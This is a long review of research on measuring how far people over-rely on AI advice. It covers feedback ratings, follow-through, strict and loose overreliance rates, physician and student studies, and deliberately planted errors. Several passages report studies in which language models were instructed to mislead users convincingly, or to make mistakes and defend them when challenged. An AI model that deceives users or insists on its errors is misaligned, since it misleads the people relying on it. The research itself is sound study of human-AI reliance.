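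People who believed their assistant was human spent an average of 948 seconds on each part of the tutorial, against 741 in the AI group with the same delay. The two groups rated helpfulness at 4.44 and 4.21 out of five, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .155). Morris and Maes conclude that the label affected how hard people worked but not how they rated the feedback.

That conclusion needs some caution. The difference in time (p = .013) missed the threshold of .01 that the researchers had set in advance to allow for testing five outcomes. More seriously, 23 of the 50 people in the human-label group didn't believe the label, and the main comparison excluded them. The remaining 27 may have been keener or more trusting to begin with, although believers and disbelievers had similar background measures. The disbelievers wrote shorter and simpler programs than people who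 knew their feedback came from an AI. Morris and Maes acknowledge that including the disbelievers lowers the human-label group's average to the AI groups' level or below.

An earlier pilot by the same researchers found a much larger effect, with people in the human-label group spending about twice as long. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Morris & Maes (2026) on "Same Feedback, Different Source"*, complained that people were citing the pilot widely even though it had only 25 volunteers. The larger study supports her caution, since the extra time fell to 28% even with the disbelievers removed. Time spent is also only a loose guide to follow-through, because a person can work longer without taking any of the advice.

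Feedback that people rate lower can improve their work more. In *Teacher, peer, or AI?*, Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues (2025) gave 90 students at the University of Zurich feedback on an assignment. Each student was randomly assigned feedback from a teacher, another student or an AI, and wasn't told which. Students rated the teachers' feedback as less fair and harder to accept, and they were less willing to revise in response to it. Yet it produced the largest improvements in argument and formal quality, while the AI's feedback produced the smallest improvement overall. However, the survey stayed open while students were revising, so some of them may have rated the feedback after using it.

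### Evidence that ratings and use go together

Some researchers have found a link between how useful people rate feedback and how much they report using it. Keller, Dresel and Daumiller (2024), in *Do achievement goals and self-efficacy matter for feedback use?*, followed 182 German students through three assignments. Students rated the usefulness of each set of comments after reading it and before revising. Those who gave higher ratings reported more use of the feedback (a correlation of 0.36) and more improvement in their work (0.58). Keller and colleagues call perceived usefulness the most important predictor of use in their model.

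Both outcomes are self-reported, and the first is an intention, because students said how much they would change just before they revised. Keller and colleagues also compared the two versions of each text using Jaccard similarity, the measure of word overlap that Welzel and Vincent used. Its correlation with usefulness was −0.12, so students who found the comments useful changed slightly more of their wording, but the link was weak enough to be due to chance. People who say that advice was useful also tend to say that they used it, perhaps because both answers express the same general opinion of it.

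These correlations compare students with one another. They can't show whether a given student acts more on the comments she rates higher, because some students rate everything generously and some revise everything thoroughly. If a log includes a rating for each piece of advice, analysts can test this by comparing how often each person followed their higher-rated and lower-rated advice.

Niousha and colleagues found a link between helpfulness ratings and logged behaviour. They used a language model to judge whether each sentence of an AI tutor's feedback had influenced the student's next version of the code, and whether the student had applied it correctly. Other things being equal, the odds of a "helpful" rating were about 1.5 times as high when students used every sentence of a message as when they used none. With nearly 3,900 ratings, the link is unlikely to be due to chance.

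However, the link is too weak to predict much. The model's pseudo-R² was 0.0047, on a scale from 0 (predicts nothing) to 1 (predicts perfectly). A model using only the teaching quality of the messages did just as well, at 0.0048, although Niousha and colleagues say that behaviour was more strongly associated with ratings than teaching quality was. The wording of the rating options would also produce some link by itself, since students whose code now worked had an obvious reason to choose "helpful, all fixed".

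*Why Some Benefit More Than Others* (Bahr, 2025) reports a larger test in which 1,507 German secondary school students wrote an argumentative essay, received automated feedback, rated its usefulness, and revised. The ratings correlated at 0.05 with the quality of the revised essay and at 0.41 with how interesting students found the task afterwards. Essay quality is not the same as follow-through, but it should rise if students act on sound advice.

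The feedback in this study was not tailored to the student, and about 29% of students received a message about something their essay already did well. They rated their messages about as useful as other students rated messages that fitted their essays, and the correlation between fit and rating was only 0.02. This is worrying for a measure of overreliance because it suggests that a rating may not show whether a person needed the advice.

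Students' general habits predicted improvement slightly better than the rating did. Students who said before the task that they usually act on feedback improved slightly more, as did those who consider feedback important. In the journal version of the study, *Automated feedback on argumentative writing* (2026), Jansen, Bahr and colleagues conclude that schools should encourage students to be receptive to feedback as well as give them good feedback. Weidlich and colleagues also found that students with more productive attitudes to feedback gained more from teachers' comments on their arguments. But in another of Bahr's studies, with 1,800 students, the "Empty Promisers", who reported seldom acting on feedback, revised about as well as the "Committed Realists", who reported acting on it often.

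Bahr also points to two earlier studies in which perceived usefulness did correlate with better performance. In both, an instructor had explained the feedback before students rated it. Bahr suspects the explanation improved their performance, but people may also give more informative ratings when they understand what they are rating.

### Who gives ratings

All of this depends on having ratings to analyse. In a laboratory everyone fills in the questionnaire, but elsewhere most people never rate the advice. Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, put AI grammar feedback into a compulsory university English course and collected 20,255 drafts from 1,899 students. Each comment had like and dislike buttons.

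About half of the students (49.76%) never opened the grammar feedback. Students viewed 19,470 of the 144,790 comments the system generated and rated 597, about 3% of those they viewed. Likes made up 92% of the ratings. Of the 259 students who rated anything, 188 did so once. The other 71, under 4% of the class, gave about two-thirds of all the ratings.

Coyne and colleagues then had four experienced English teachers evaluate a sample of the comments. The teachers rated overall quality on a five-point scale, giving an average of 4.12 to comments students had liked, 3.83 to those they had disliked, and 4.04 to those they had viewed without rating. These differences were not statistically significant. Likes also had no statistically significant link to the teachers' yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a comment was factually correct.

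That doesn't show that students can't recognise a wrong comment. They gave only about 45 dislikes, and the teachers judged at least 92% of comments correct under every version of the system, so there were few errors to detect. The teachers also sometimes disagreed with one another.

Comparing versions of the system is more informative. One version filled in fixed templates, and the other two used a language model to write the comments. In the teachers' general sample, only 28% of the template comments explained what was wrong and why, compared with at least 98% for the other versions. The template comments averaged 3.14 for overall quality, against 4.36 and 4.51. Students liked 90% of the template comments they rated, against 93% and 95% for the others. The likes ranked the versions in nearly the same order as the quality scores, but they made a large difference in quality look small.

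Coyne and colleagues do not report whether students made the suggested corrections, so their study can't test whether likes predict action. But it shows how badly such a test could go wrong if it used only rated comments. Suppose users view 1,000 suggestions and follow 400 of them, and that people are more inclined to rate advice they have used:

| Rating | Suggestions | Followed | Follow-through rate |
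|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 27 | 23 | 85% |
| Thumbs-down | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| No rating | 970 | 376 | 39% |
| **All** | **1,000** | **400** | **40%** |

Among the 30 rated suggestions, the follow-through rate is 80%, twice the true rate. A thumbs-up does predict action here, but under 3% of the suggestions received one, including only 23 of the 400 that people followed. Researchers should therefore keep "no rating" as a separate category rather than delete those rows or count them as approval.

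Missing ratings can also distort a comparison between two systems. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) tested a tool that helps university staff write feedback. Staff who had the tool gave more feedback and wrote longer comments, and students' usefulness ratings were nearly the same with and without it. But students could rate only the feedback they received, and the tool led staff to comment on work they would otherwise have left without comments. The two sets of ratings therefore cover different selections of students and assignments, so similar averages don't prove equal quality.

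### Using ratings alongside action

A rating can still help find bad advice, particularly if people can say what was wrong. In the English course, students gave 22 written reasons for a dislike, all concerning a wrong comment or a misplaced highlight. That is far too few to estimate how often the system made mistakes, but each reason gave the developers a specific comment to check.

Ratings also measure whether people like the service, which matters in its own right. Students in Bahr's study who found the feedback useful were more interested in the task afterwards, and a company may care whether users enjoy an assistant enough to return to it. But it is a mistake to report high ratings as evidence that users act on the assistant's advice.

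Ratings are most informative when compared with what the person did. If people rate a suggestion highly but don't follow it, the likely explanation is a practical obstacle, such as lack of time or not knowing how to make the change. If they rate it poorly but follow it, they may have felt obliged to or accepted it by default. A single score that averages ratings with follow-through hides both patterns.

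When an answer key exists, the researcher can also compare the ratings of correct and incorrect advice. A user who follows a wrong suggestion and gives it a thumbs-up has still relied on the assistant incorrectly, and the rating suggests that they didn't notice the error. If wrong suggestions get about the same ratings as correct ones across many users, a high average rating isn't evidence that people are relying on the assistant correctly.

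## Score follow-through against a known correct answer

Neither a rating nor a follow-through rate shows whether someone followed the right advice. With an answer key, a researcher can simply count. Suppose a bookkeeper checks 100 expenses against her company's rules. For each one, she decides whether to allow it, reads an AI assistant's recommendation, and then makes a final decision. An auditor who has seen neither opinion later rules on all 100. By the auditor's rulings, the assistant was right about 80 expenses and wrong about 20:

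| | Followed | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct advice** | 71 | 9 | 80 |
| **Wrong advice** | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| **Total** | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Her follow-through rate was 84%. She relied on the assistant correctly in 78 cases, following correct advice 71 times and declining wrong advice seven times. If she had accepted every recommendation, she would have relied on it correctly in 80 cases.

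### Two ways to count the same mistakes

The loose overreliance rate is the share of wrong advice that she followed, 13/20 or 65%. Of all the advice she followed, 13/84 or 15% was wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) calls this second figure "false trust".

The false trust rate depends heavily on how often the assistant is wrong. Someone who accepts everything has a false trust rate of 50% with an assistant that is wrong half the time and 5% with one that is wrong one time in twenty, even though she is equally careless in both cases.

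The two figures can rank the same groups in opposite orders. Palod and colleagues asked 125 people to judge AI answers, half of them wrong, to difficult science and mathematics problems. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 47.3% among people who saw only the answer and 43.9% among people who also read an explanation arguing for it. But the paper's accuracy figures imply that people accepted more of the wrong answers with the explanation, about 58% compared with 53%. False trust was still lower with the explanation because people also accepted many more of the correct answers. With 25 people in each group, these differences could easily be chance, but they show why a measure of how well people catch mistakes should be calculated as a share of the wrong advice.

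### Adding the person's first answer

The bookkeeper made a decision before she saw each recommendation, so we can divide her cases further:

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Followed | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The strict overreliance rate uses only the first row. Her initial answer was right in 12 of the 20 cases where the assistant was wrong, and she gave it up in six of those 12, a rate of 50%.

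The loose rate may matter more to her employer, who pays her to catch errors and would want to know that she missed 13 out of 20 (65%). The strict rate is better evidence that the assistant misled her.

Schemmer and colleagues turned the first-answer approach into two rates in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022):

relative AI reliance = correct advice adopted when first wrong / all correct advice received when first wrong

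relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice / all right answers that met wrong advice

The bookkeeper's relative AI reliance is 21/30, or 70%, and her relative self-reliance is 6/12, or 50%. Higher is better for both, and strict overreliance is 100% minus relative self-reliance. Someone who always follows the assistant scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse, so either rate is of little use without the other.

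Both rates leave out the 58 of 100 cases where she and the assistant agreed from the start. Her relative self-reliance is calculated from 12 decisions.

### Other measures in use

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, list the measures that researchers have used for reliance and point out their limitations. Many of them need no answer key, which makes them attractive for logs. Four of the main ones look like this for the bookkeeper:

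| Measure | Calculation | Her result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the advice / all decisions | 84% | Includes cases where she already agreed |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the advice / initial disagreements | 27/42 (64%) | Treats good and bad switches alike |
| Weight of advice | Distance she moved / distance from her first answer to the advice | Not applicable | Informative only for numbers |
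| Influence index | Agreement after advice − agreement before, each corrected for chance | 26 points before the correction | Treats good and bad influence alike |

Suppose a user estimates a refund at £100, the assistant recommends £140, and the user settles on £110. The user has moved £10 across a £40 gap, so the weight of advice is 0.25.

Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis before and after seeing AI advice. Radiologists reading knee scans and orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays agreed with the AI in their final diagnoses at almost the same rate (71% and 72%), so the two groups would look alike in a log of final decisions alone. But the radiologists switched to the AI's answer in only 3% of cases, compared with 19% for the orthopaedists. The 19% is a rough figure because the X-ray study had just seven participants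 and 12 images.

They also suggest using the cases where the person and the AI agree. If a clinician is right, the AI confirms it, and her confidence rises, they count this as appropriate reliance. If both are wrong but her confidence falls, they count it as appropriate doubt. This requires asking for her confidence twice, and her confidence may change for reasons other than the advice.

Campagner and colleagues measure "automation bias" as an odds ratio that compares how often people give up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they keep it. They treat values at or below about 1 as showing no significant sign of bias. The bookkeeper gave up six right answers and kept six, so she scores exactly 1, although wrong advice misled her half the time. Campagner and colleagues write that the ratio reaches 1 only when relative self-reliance is zero, but their own formula gives 1 when it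 is 50%.

Papers also use different names for the same outcome, so it's safer to compare the underlying counts. If someone starts out wrong and adopts correct advice, Campagner and colleagues call it "beneficial over-reliance", whereas *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls it "correct AI reliance".

### Following too often, or at the wrong times

People with AI help often do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone, which suggests they should follow it more. But when researchers score these experiments by the loose definition, they often find that most of the lost accuracy comes from following wrong advice, which suggests the opposite. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo and colleagues attribute this contradiction to a definition that mixes how often people follow the AI with how well they choose when to follow it.

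They define the reliance level as the probability that someone chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. The bookkeeper disagreed with the assistant 42 times and followed it in 27 of those cases, so her reliance level is 64%. To judge whether that is too high, they compare her with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. Suppose the receipts contain enough detail to show who is right every time:

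| Choices in the 42 disagreements | Times followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the assistant | 42 | 30 |
| Ideal choices | 30 | 42 |
| Ideal choices, limited to following 27 times | 27 | 39 |
| What the bookkeeper did | 27 | 27 |

She made 15 fewer right decisions than the ideal. She lost three by following the assistant slightly too rarely (42 − 39), which Guo and colleagues call "reliance loss". She lost the other 12 by following it on the wrong occasions (39 − 27), which they call "discrimination loss". To compare studies, they divide each loss by the difference between the ideal score and the score from always or never following the AI, whichever is higher. That difference is 12 here, so her losses are 0.25 and 1.0.

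So by this account, a bookkeeper who followed 65% of the wrong advice still followed the assistant slightly less often than she should have. Telling her to be more sceptical would probably make her decisions worse, because she would also reject more correct advice. She needs help recognising which recommendations are doubtful.

The result depends on what the ideal decision-maker could know. If wrong recommendations looked exactly like correct ones, the ideal decision-maker could do no better than always follow the assistant, and would make 30 right decisions instead of 42. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound, which treats every case as fully distinguishable, and a lower bound, which groups similar cases together. They report that their conclusions held under both.

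They then reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with the help of an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people overrely. Guo and colleagues agreed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this hurt their performance very little. Misjudging which questions to follow it on hurt far more. In another of the experiments, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting their opinions. Such a study can't show much about when people should overrule an AI.

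The framework also weighs errors by their consequences. If the person and the AI are about equally likely to be right, choosing the wrong one hardly matters on average, but the ordinary rates count that error the same as ignoring a much better opinion. To use the framework, a researcher needs the person's own answer, the correct answer, and a value for each outcome, and few logs contain all three.

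### A study of 46 physicians

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, applied Schemmer and colleagues' two rates to medical advice. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question, and cites the passages it used. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations, rated whether each citation supported the answer, and kept or changed their own answer. The exam questions came with an answer key, and CORA produced the wrong answers itself.

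Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Relative AI reliance was 64.3%. Relative self-reliance was 64.6%, so physicians who were right when CORA was wrong gave up the right answer about a third of the time.

The two definitions of overreliance also give very different rates when applied to the published counts. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Physicians were right at first in 48 of the 92 and were misled in 17 of those, a strict rate of 35%. They were wrong at first in the other 44 and stayed wrong, so they ended up wrong in 61 of the 92, or 66%. In some of those 44, they may have kept a wrong answer that differed from CORA's, so the share of decisions that followed its advice could be lower than 66%.

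How physicians rated the citations was closely linked to what they did:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice when first wrong | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

A convincing citation may make people abandon right answers, but Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so someone who was already partly persuaded may have been more likely to call a passage supportive. The second row is also based on only 48 decisions.

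The physicians had reason to consider the citations, because apparent support was a useful sign on average. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where a majority of raters found a supportive citation, and on 65.8% of the others. But the sign failed in the cases where the physicians most needed a warning.

Other research has found a similar trade-off with explanations. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people shown explanations with examples adopted more correct advice than people shown explanations based on features of the case. They also kept fewer of their own right answers than people shown no explanation, though the drop could have been as small as 1% or as large as 25%. The effect did not appear in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference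 well within chance.

### How asking for a first answer changes behaviour

Chanda and colleagues could calculate strict rates because every physician had to answer alone first. Someone using an assistant at work might read its answer before forming an opinion. Answering first could make people think harder and so catch more mistakes, but it could also make them defend a wrong answer because they had committed to it. These effects would push the measured rates in different directions and may not cancel out.

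Answering a question a second time can also change the answer. Of the 23 answers that physicians changed from right to wrong, only 17 came after wrong advice, so CORA must have been right in the other six cases. CORA probably didn't cause those six changes, since it agreed with the physicians' original answers. The physicians may have misread something or changed their minds, and some of the 110 corrections may have happened for similar reasons. The study had no group that answered twice without seeing advice, so it can't separate CORA's influence from the effect of a second attempt.

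In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction alongside the case, while others gave their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. The two groups showed no clear differences in accuracy or types of error. But Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that an ideal decision-maker could have performed better in one group than in the other, so similar accuracy doesn't prove that both groups used the AI's advice equally well.

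A company could test how asking for a first answer affects its own users by having a random half answer before seeing the advice, then comparing how often each half follows the same advice. If the two rates are close, the strict rates from the half that answers first are a reasonable estimate for the other half. If people who answer first follow much less advice, the strict rates reflect more careful use than usual.

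### Planting errors

Wrong advice is often rare, and an answer key for ordinary work takes a lot of work to make. Researchers can get around both problems by deliberately planting errors in the advice to see whether people catch them. They know where the planted errors are, so they don't need to check everything. But the rest of the advice is unchecked and may contain real mistakes, so a person who declines it hasn't necessarily underrelied.

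Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose that organisations routinely plant mistakes in AI output and see whether staff catch them. They compare these "reliance drills" to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. An organisation would choose a suitable mistake, assess the risk, run the drill, check for any harm, and then help people who missed the mistake, starting with a simple warning. In their main example, doctors use an AI to draft replies to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a small medical error. If a doctor tries to send a draft with an error, the system blocks it.

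Language models can also produce the mistakes. Hunter and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a question about a heart sound that indicates a hole between the heart's upper chambers, and instructed it to mislead the user convincingly. It gave a narrowed valve as the cause, with a plausible explanation.

They haven't run a drill, so their work doesn't show whether drills reduce overreliance. They sketch a trial with at least 150 medical students to test this. They admit that drills could make staff anxious, lead them to reject good advice, or drive them to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. In some settings, such as nuclear command, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

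Planting one error in a thousand drafts also gives too few errors to judge an individual doctor. A doctor who sends 50 AI-drafted emails a day would see about 12 planted errors in a working year. If she caught nine of them, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. An organisation could still get a useful average by combining results from a hundred doctors.

A drill on its own can't establish overreliance in the strict sense either, which Hunter and colleagues define as following advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. A medical student who accepts a wrong heart diagnosis may not have known the right one. Researchers can partly solve this by first giving the same problems, without advice, to similar people, and then planting errors only in the advice for problems that most of them solved.

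### Linking planted errors to behaviour in the log

A company might be able to spot overreliance without an answer key if certain clicks and keystrokes reliably accompany missed errors. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for such behaviour. They recruited 77 people from two universities to do three tasks with a GPT-4-based chatbot, which they had instructed to make specific mistakes and defend them if challenged.

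| Task | What the researchers planted | How they scored overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking | How much worse people did with the AI than on a similar exercise alone |
| Summarise a 700-word article about sneezing | 11 altered facts | Share of the 11 that appeared in the summary |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices | Share of the 20 that appeared in the plan |

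For example, experts rank a box of matches last for use on the moon because matches can't burn without oxygen. The chatbot ranked them third and gave a reason.

Of the three scores, the ranking score comes closest to the strict definition of overreliance because it accounts for how well people do alone. But the researchers rescaled it between the lowest and highest scores in the group, so it shows who was more affected than others, not how often anyone was misled. People can do well on the other two scores by leaving things out. A person who writes a very short summary will repeat few of the altered facts, whether or not she noticed they were wrong.

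Liu and colleagues then cut the logs into overlapping segments of 10 to 60 seconds and used a neural network to group similar segments. They compared the overreliance scores of each group with the rest and interpreted the groups that stood out, checking their interpretations against people's descriptions of their strategies. This gave five patterns:

| Behaviour | Task | People with high scores | People with low scores | Approximate number of people |
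|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text | 32 |
| Reading the task first | Article and trip | No matching pattern | Scrolled through the task before using the AI | 22 and 13 |
| Consulting the AI's answer | Ranking | Returned to it for each item | Read it, then ranked several items alone | 25 |
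| Moving around the page | Article | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | Made small edits in specific places | 34 |
| Hesitating before a question | Ranking | Paused, questioned the AI, then accepted its answer | No matching pattern | 9 |

The paper gives no effect size for any pattern, so we can't tell which is the best warning sign or how many careful people each would wrongly flag. The analysis produced 154 groups of segments, of which 54 passed the researchers' consistency checks, and 18 of those had significantly high or low overreliance scores. That is more than chance would normally produce from 54 independent tests, but these tests were far from independent, because each person's single score per task applied to all their segments and neighbouring segments shared most of their content. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model.

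A bigger problem with using the patterns to detect overreliance is that the chatbot gave planted misinformation in all three tasks, so anyone who pasted long passages without editing was likely to paste in some mistakes. With a reliable assistant, the same behaviour might be a quick and sensible way to plan a trip. The copying pattern therefore seems to indicate high follow-through, which is overreliance only when the advice is wrong.

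Careful reading at the start is more promising, because it appeared in two tasks and isn't itself a way of using the AI's text. But in the article task it also appeared in some groups with unremarkable overreliance scores. The evidence for the hesitation pattern comes from nine people, and the pattern may partly reflect the chatbot's instructions. The chatbot defended its mistakes when participants questioned it, whereas an ordinary assistant might have admitted them.

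### Checking that planted errors are a fair test

Results from planted errors apply to ordinary use only if people respond to planted errors much as they do to real ones. Liu and colleagues kept their planted errors fluent and plausible, and pilot participants found them natural, but the researchers acknowledge that a mistake produced on instruction may differ from one that arises on its own. One check is to mix planted errors with real ones that users or auditors have found, and see whether experts can tell them apart. A better check is to compare how often users catch each kind. If users catch 70% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, the planted errors are too easy to catch.

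Researchers can also use real AI errors instead of inventing them. Palod and colleagues used wrong answers that a language model had given, and chose the problems so that each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones. This makes the kind of error realistic, but not the frequency. The researchers set the error rate at 50% because with a nearly perfect AI, even people who accepted every answer would seem to do well.

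How often errors occur probably affects users' behaviour as well as the arithmetic. Users who find several mistakes in an hour have good reason to check everything, but they may stop checking if they go a month without seeing one. CORA was wrong in about one decision in eight, compared with one in two in Palod and colleagues' study and one planted error in a thousand in the proposed email drill. A catch rate measured at one of these frequencies may not hold at another. A company could test this by planting errors at different rates for different groups of users and comparing their catch rates.

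People may also realise that they are being tested. To reduce this risk, Liu and colleagues left some items in their original order so that participants wouldn't quickly notice the AI's mistakes and stop using it. Morris and Maes found with their human label that participants don't always believe what researchers tell them. Asking people afterwards whether they suspected anything is useful, but the question itself may make them suspicious in hindsight. Researchers can also check the log. If people start declining correct advice much more often after their first planted error, the test has changed the behaviour it was supposed to measure.

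The behaviour patterns need a separate trial before anyone applies them to logs without an answer key. Researchers should define each pattern in advance, look for it in new people doing a different task, and check whether those who show it miss more errors. The trial should include sessions where the assistant is right. If people flagged for heavy copying in those sessions do at least as well as everyone else, the flag is detecting follow-through rather than overreliance. It might still be good enough for a gentle prompt, such as highlighting names and prices in pasted text for the user to check, as Liu and colleagues suggest, but it would be a poor basis for telling an employee that she relies too much on AI.

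## Count advice that says nothing needs changing

When an assistant approves a piece of work, a person follows that advice by leaving the work alone. If the approval was wrong, she has overrelied on the assistant, but a log of copying, pasting and editing won't show it.

Suppose the man's expense claim has 20 lines. The assistant suggests changing five and approves the other 15. He changes two of the five, so he followed 40% of the suggestions. He also leaves all 15 approved lines alone, so counting approvals, he followed 17 of 20 pieces of advice, or 85%. If three of the approved lines break the company's rules, he followed wrong advice three times, and nobody could tell that from his edits.

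People use approvals as advice. In *Towards Just-in-Time Adaptive Feedback* (2026), students explained how they would approach a quiz question and got feedback from a language model before answering. About 78% called it helpful, and around half valued it for confirming that they had understood.

### What students did with wrong marks

Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues (2024), in *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*, studied American 13- and 14-year-olds who wrote essays about the physics of a roller coaster. PyrEval, an older kind of system than today's chatbots, searched each essay for six key ideas. It gave the student a chart with a green tick beside each idea it detected, an orange question mark beside each one it didn't, and an estimate of its own accuracy. The students, who knew the marks could be wrong, then revised their essays.

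The researchers hand-checked all 360 marks PyrEval gave to the first drafts of 60 students and found 91 errors. PyrEval had marked 67 missing ideas as present (wrong approvals) and 24 ideas as missing when they were in the essay (false alarms).

| PyrEval's mark | Cases | Student revised the idea | Student left it alone | Followed the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Missing", correct | 81 | about 58 | about 23 | 72% |
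| "Missing", wrong | 24 | 22 | 2 | 92% |
| "Present", wrong | 67 | 15 | 52 | 78% |
| "Present", correct | 188 | not reported | not reported | unknown |

The two middle rows come directly from the paper, and the top row is a calculation from its totals. PyrEval marked 105 ideas as missing, and students acted on 76.1% of those marks, or about 80. Of the 105 marks, 24 were false alarms, and students acted on 22 of them. That leaves 81 correct marks, of which students acted on about 58.

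Dey and colleagues emphasise that students "addressed" 92% of the false alarms but only 22% of the wrong approvals. Revising an idea meant following the chart after a false alarm but overruling it after a wrong approval. Students therefore followed 92% of the false alarms and 78% of the wrong approvals, a much smaller difference. In total, they followed 74 of the 91 wrong marks, but only 22 of those 74 would appear in an edit log, because following an approval meant leaving the idea unchanged.

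The calculation also suggests that students acted on "missing" marks more often when the marks were wrong (92%) than when they were right (72%). The evidence is weak because only 24 of these marks were wrong. If students had acted on three fewer of those 24, the 92% would have been 79%. A Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.06, and even that figure relies on treating marks on the same student's essay as independent.

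There are also innocent explanations. Students who had already included an idea understood it well enough to write it again more clearly, whereas those who had left it out may not have known what to write. PyrEval may also have missed ideas because the sentences were unclear, in which case rewriting them was sensible. And repeating a correct idea does little harm to a school essay, so following a false alarm was a reasonable precaution.

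We also can't attribute all 52 of the missing ideas that students left out again to the chart, because some students would have left them out without any feedback, and the study had no group that revised without feedback. The missing figures in the bottom row also matter, because if students revised about 22% of the ideas that PyrEval had correctly marked as present, the 15 revisions probably came from general tidying rather than from noticing errors. Dey and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on learning among 34 students with complete test scores.

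PyrEval got a quarter of its marks wrong, and newer systems can do far better. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that human tutors in UK classrooms found factual errors in five of the 3,617 messages that an AI tutor drafted, about 0.1%. That rate isn't directly comparable with PyrEval's because it counts only factual errors, and a message that moves on to the next question without mentioning a pupil's mistake may contain none.

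### Why people miss a wrong approval

In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023) measured how each kind of grading error affects learning. Students on an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois read short pieces of Python code and explained them in plain English. An automatic grader marked each answer right or wrong and always showed some sample answers. The course's real grader was about 87% accurate, about the same as its teaching assistants. To produce more errors, the researchers secretly made the grader mark two problems right and two wrong whatever the student wrote, and told everyone afterwards.

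Students then answered slightly altered versions of the same problems, for example with a "less than" sign turned into "greater than". The analysis included 29 students who talked through their answers with an interviewer and 36 who worked alone on an online survey. Nobody can randomly assign a student to write a wrong answer, so the researchers used a statistical model to adjust for things like confidence, the difficulty of the question and expected grade. The model gave these chances of a correct answer on the altered version:

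| First answer | Grader's mark | Interviews | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 40% | 37% |
| Wrong | Right (wrong approval) | 29% | 16% |
| Right | Right | 67% | 67% |
| Right | Wrong (false alarm) | 62% | 36% |

Wrong approvals reduced learning in both settings. False alarms reduced it in the survey, but the five-point gap in the interviews could easily be chance. Li and colleagues suspect that students thought harder when they explained their reasoning to an interviewer, and that this protected their learning even though false alarms still led some of them to doubt correct answers.

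Students failed to catch wrong approvals partly because they spent less time reading the feedback. In the survey, they spent about 4.8 seconds on it when the grader correctly marked them wrong, and 1.4 seconds less when it wrongly marked them right. One interviewee, who usually skipped the sample answers, said their reaction without reading them would have been "Okay, sweet, I'm right."

Students who spent longer reading the feedback were more likely to admit a mistake, but among those who spent equal time on it, students whose wrong answers the grader had approved were still less likely to do so. Some compared a wrong answer with the samples and called the two "similar". In the interviews, students recognised that their answer was wrong 73% of the time when the grader marked it wrong and 37% when it approved the answer. The gap was wider in the survey, 75% versus 20%. But students there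 had to press a button to disagree with the grader, and the researchers counted not pressing it as agreement, so some of that gap may reflect the effort of pressing the button.

In the survey, students who expected an A detected fewer wrong approvals than the rest (about 18% compared with 28%), perhaps because they were more confident in their answers. Their chance of getting the altered problem right also fell further, from 45% to 19%, while the other students' chance fell from 24% to 11%, although it had less room to fall.

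All of this compares a wrong approval with a correct mark. It shows what a student loses when the grader fails, but not whether a wrong approval is worse than having no grader.

### Whether doubt protects people

Research on automated writing feedback gives mixed evidence on whether people who expect mistakes check more. *L2 learners' engagement with automated feedback* (Liu and Yu, 2022) describes a 2017 study by Bai and Hu of Pigai, a Chinese system that marks English essays. The students took up only 11.5% of the feedback, and about 60% of their revisions were successful. Bai and Hu suggested that doubts about accuracy may have led students to reject feedback. With an error-prone tool, rejecting some of it was probably good judgement.

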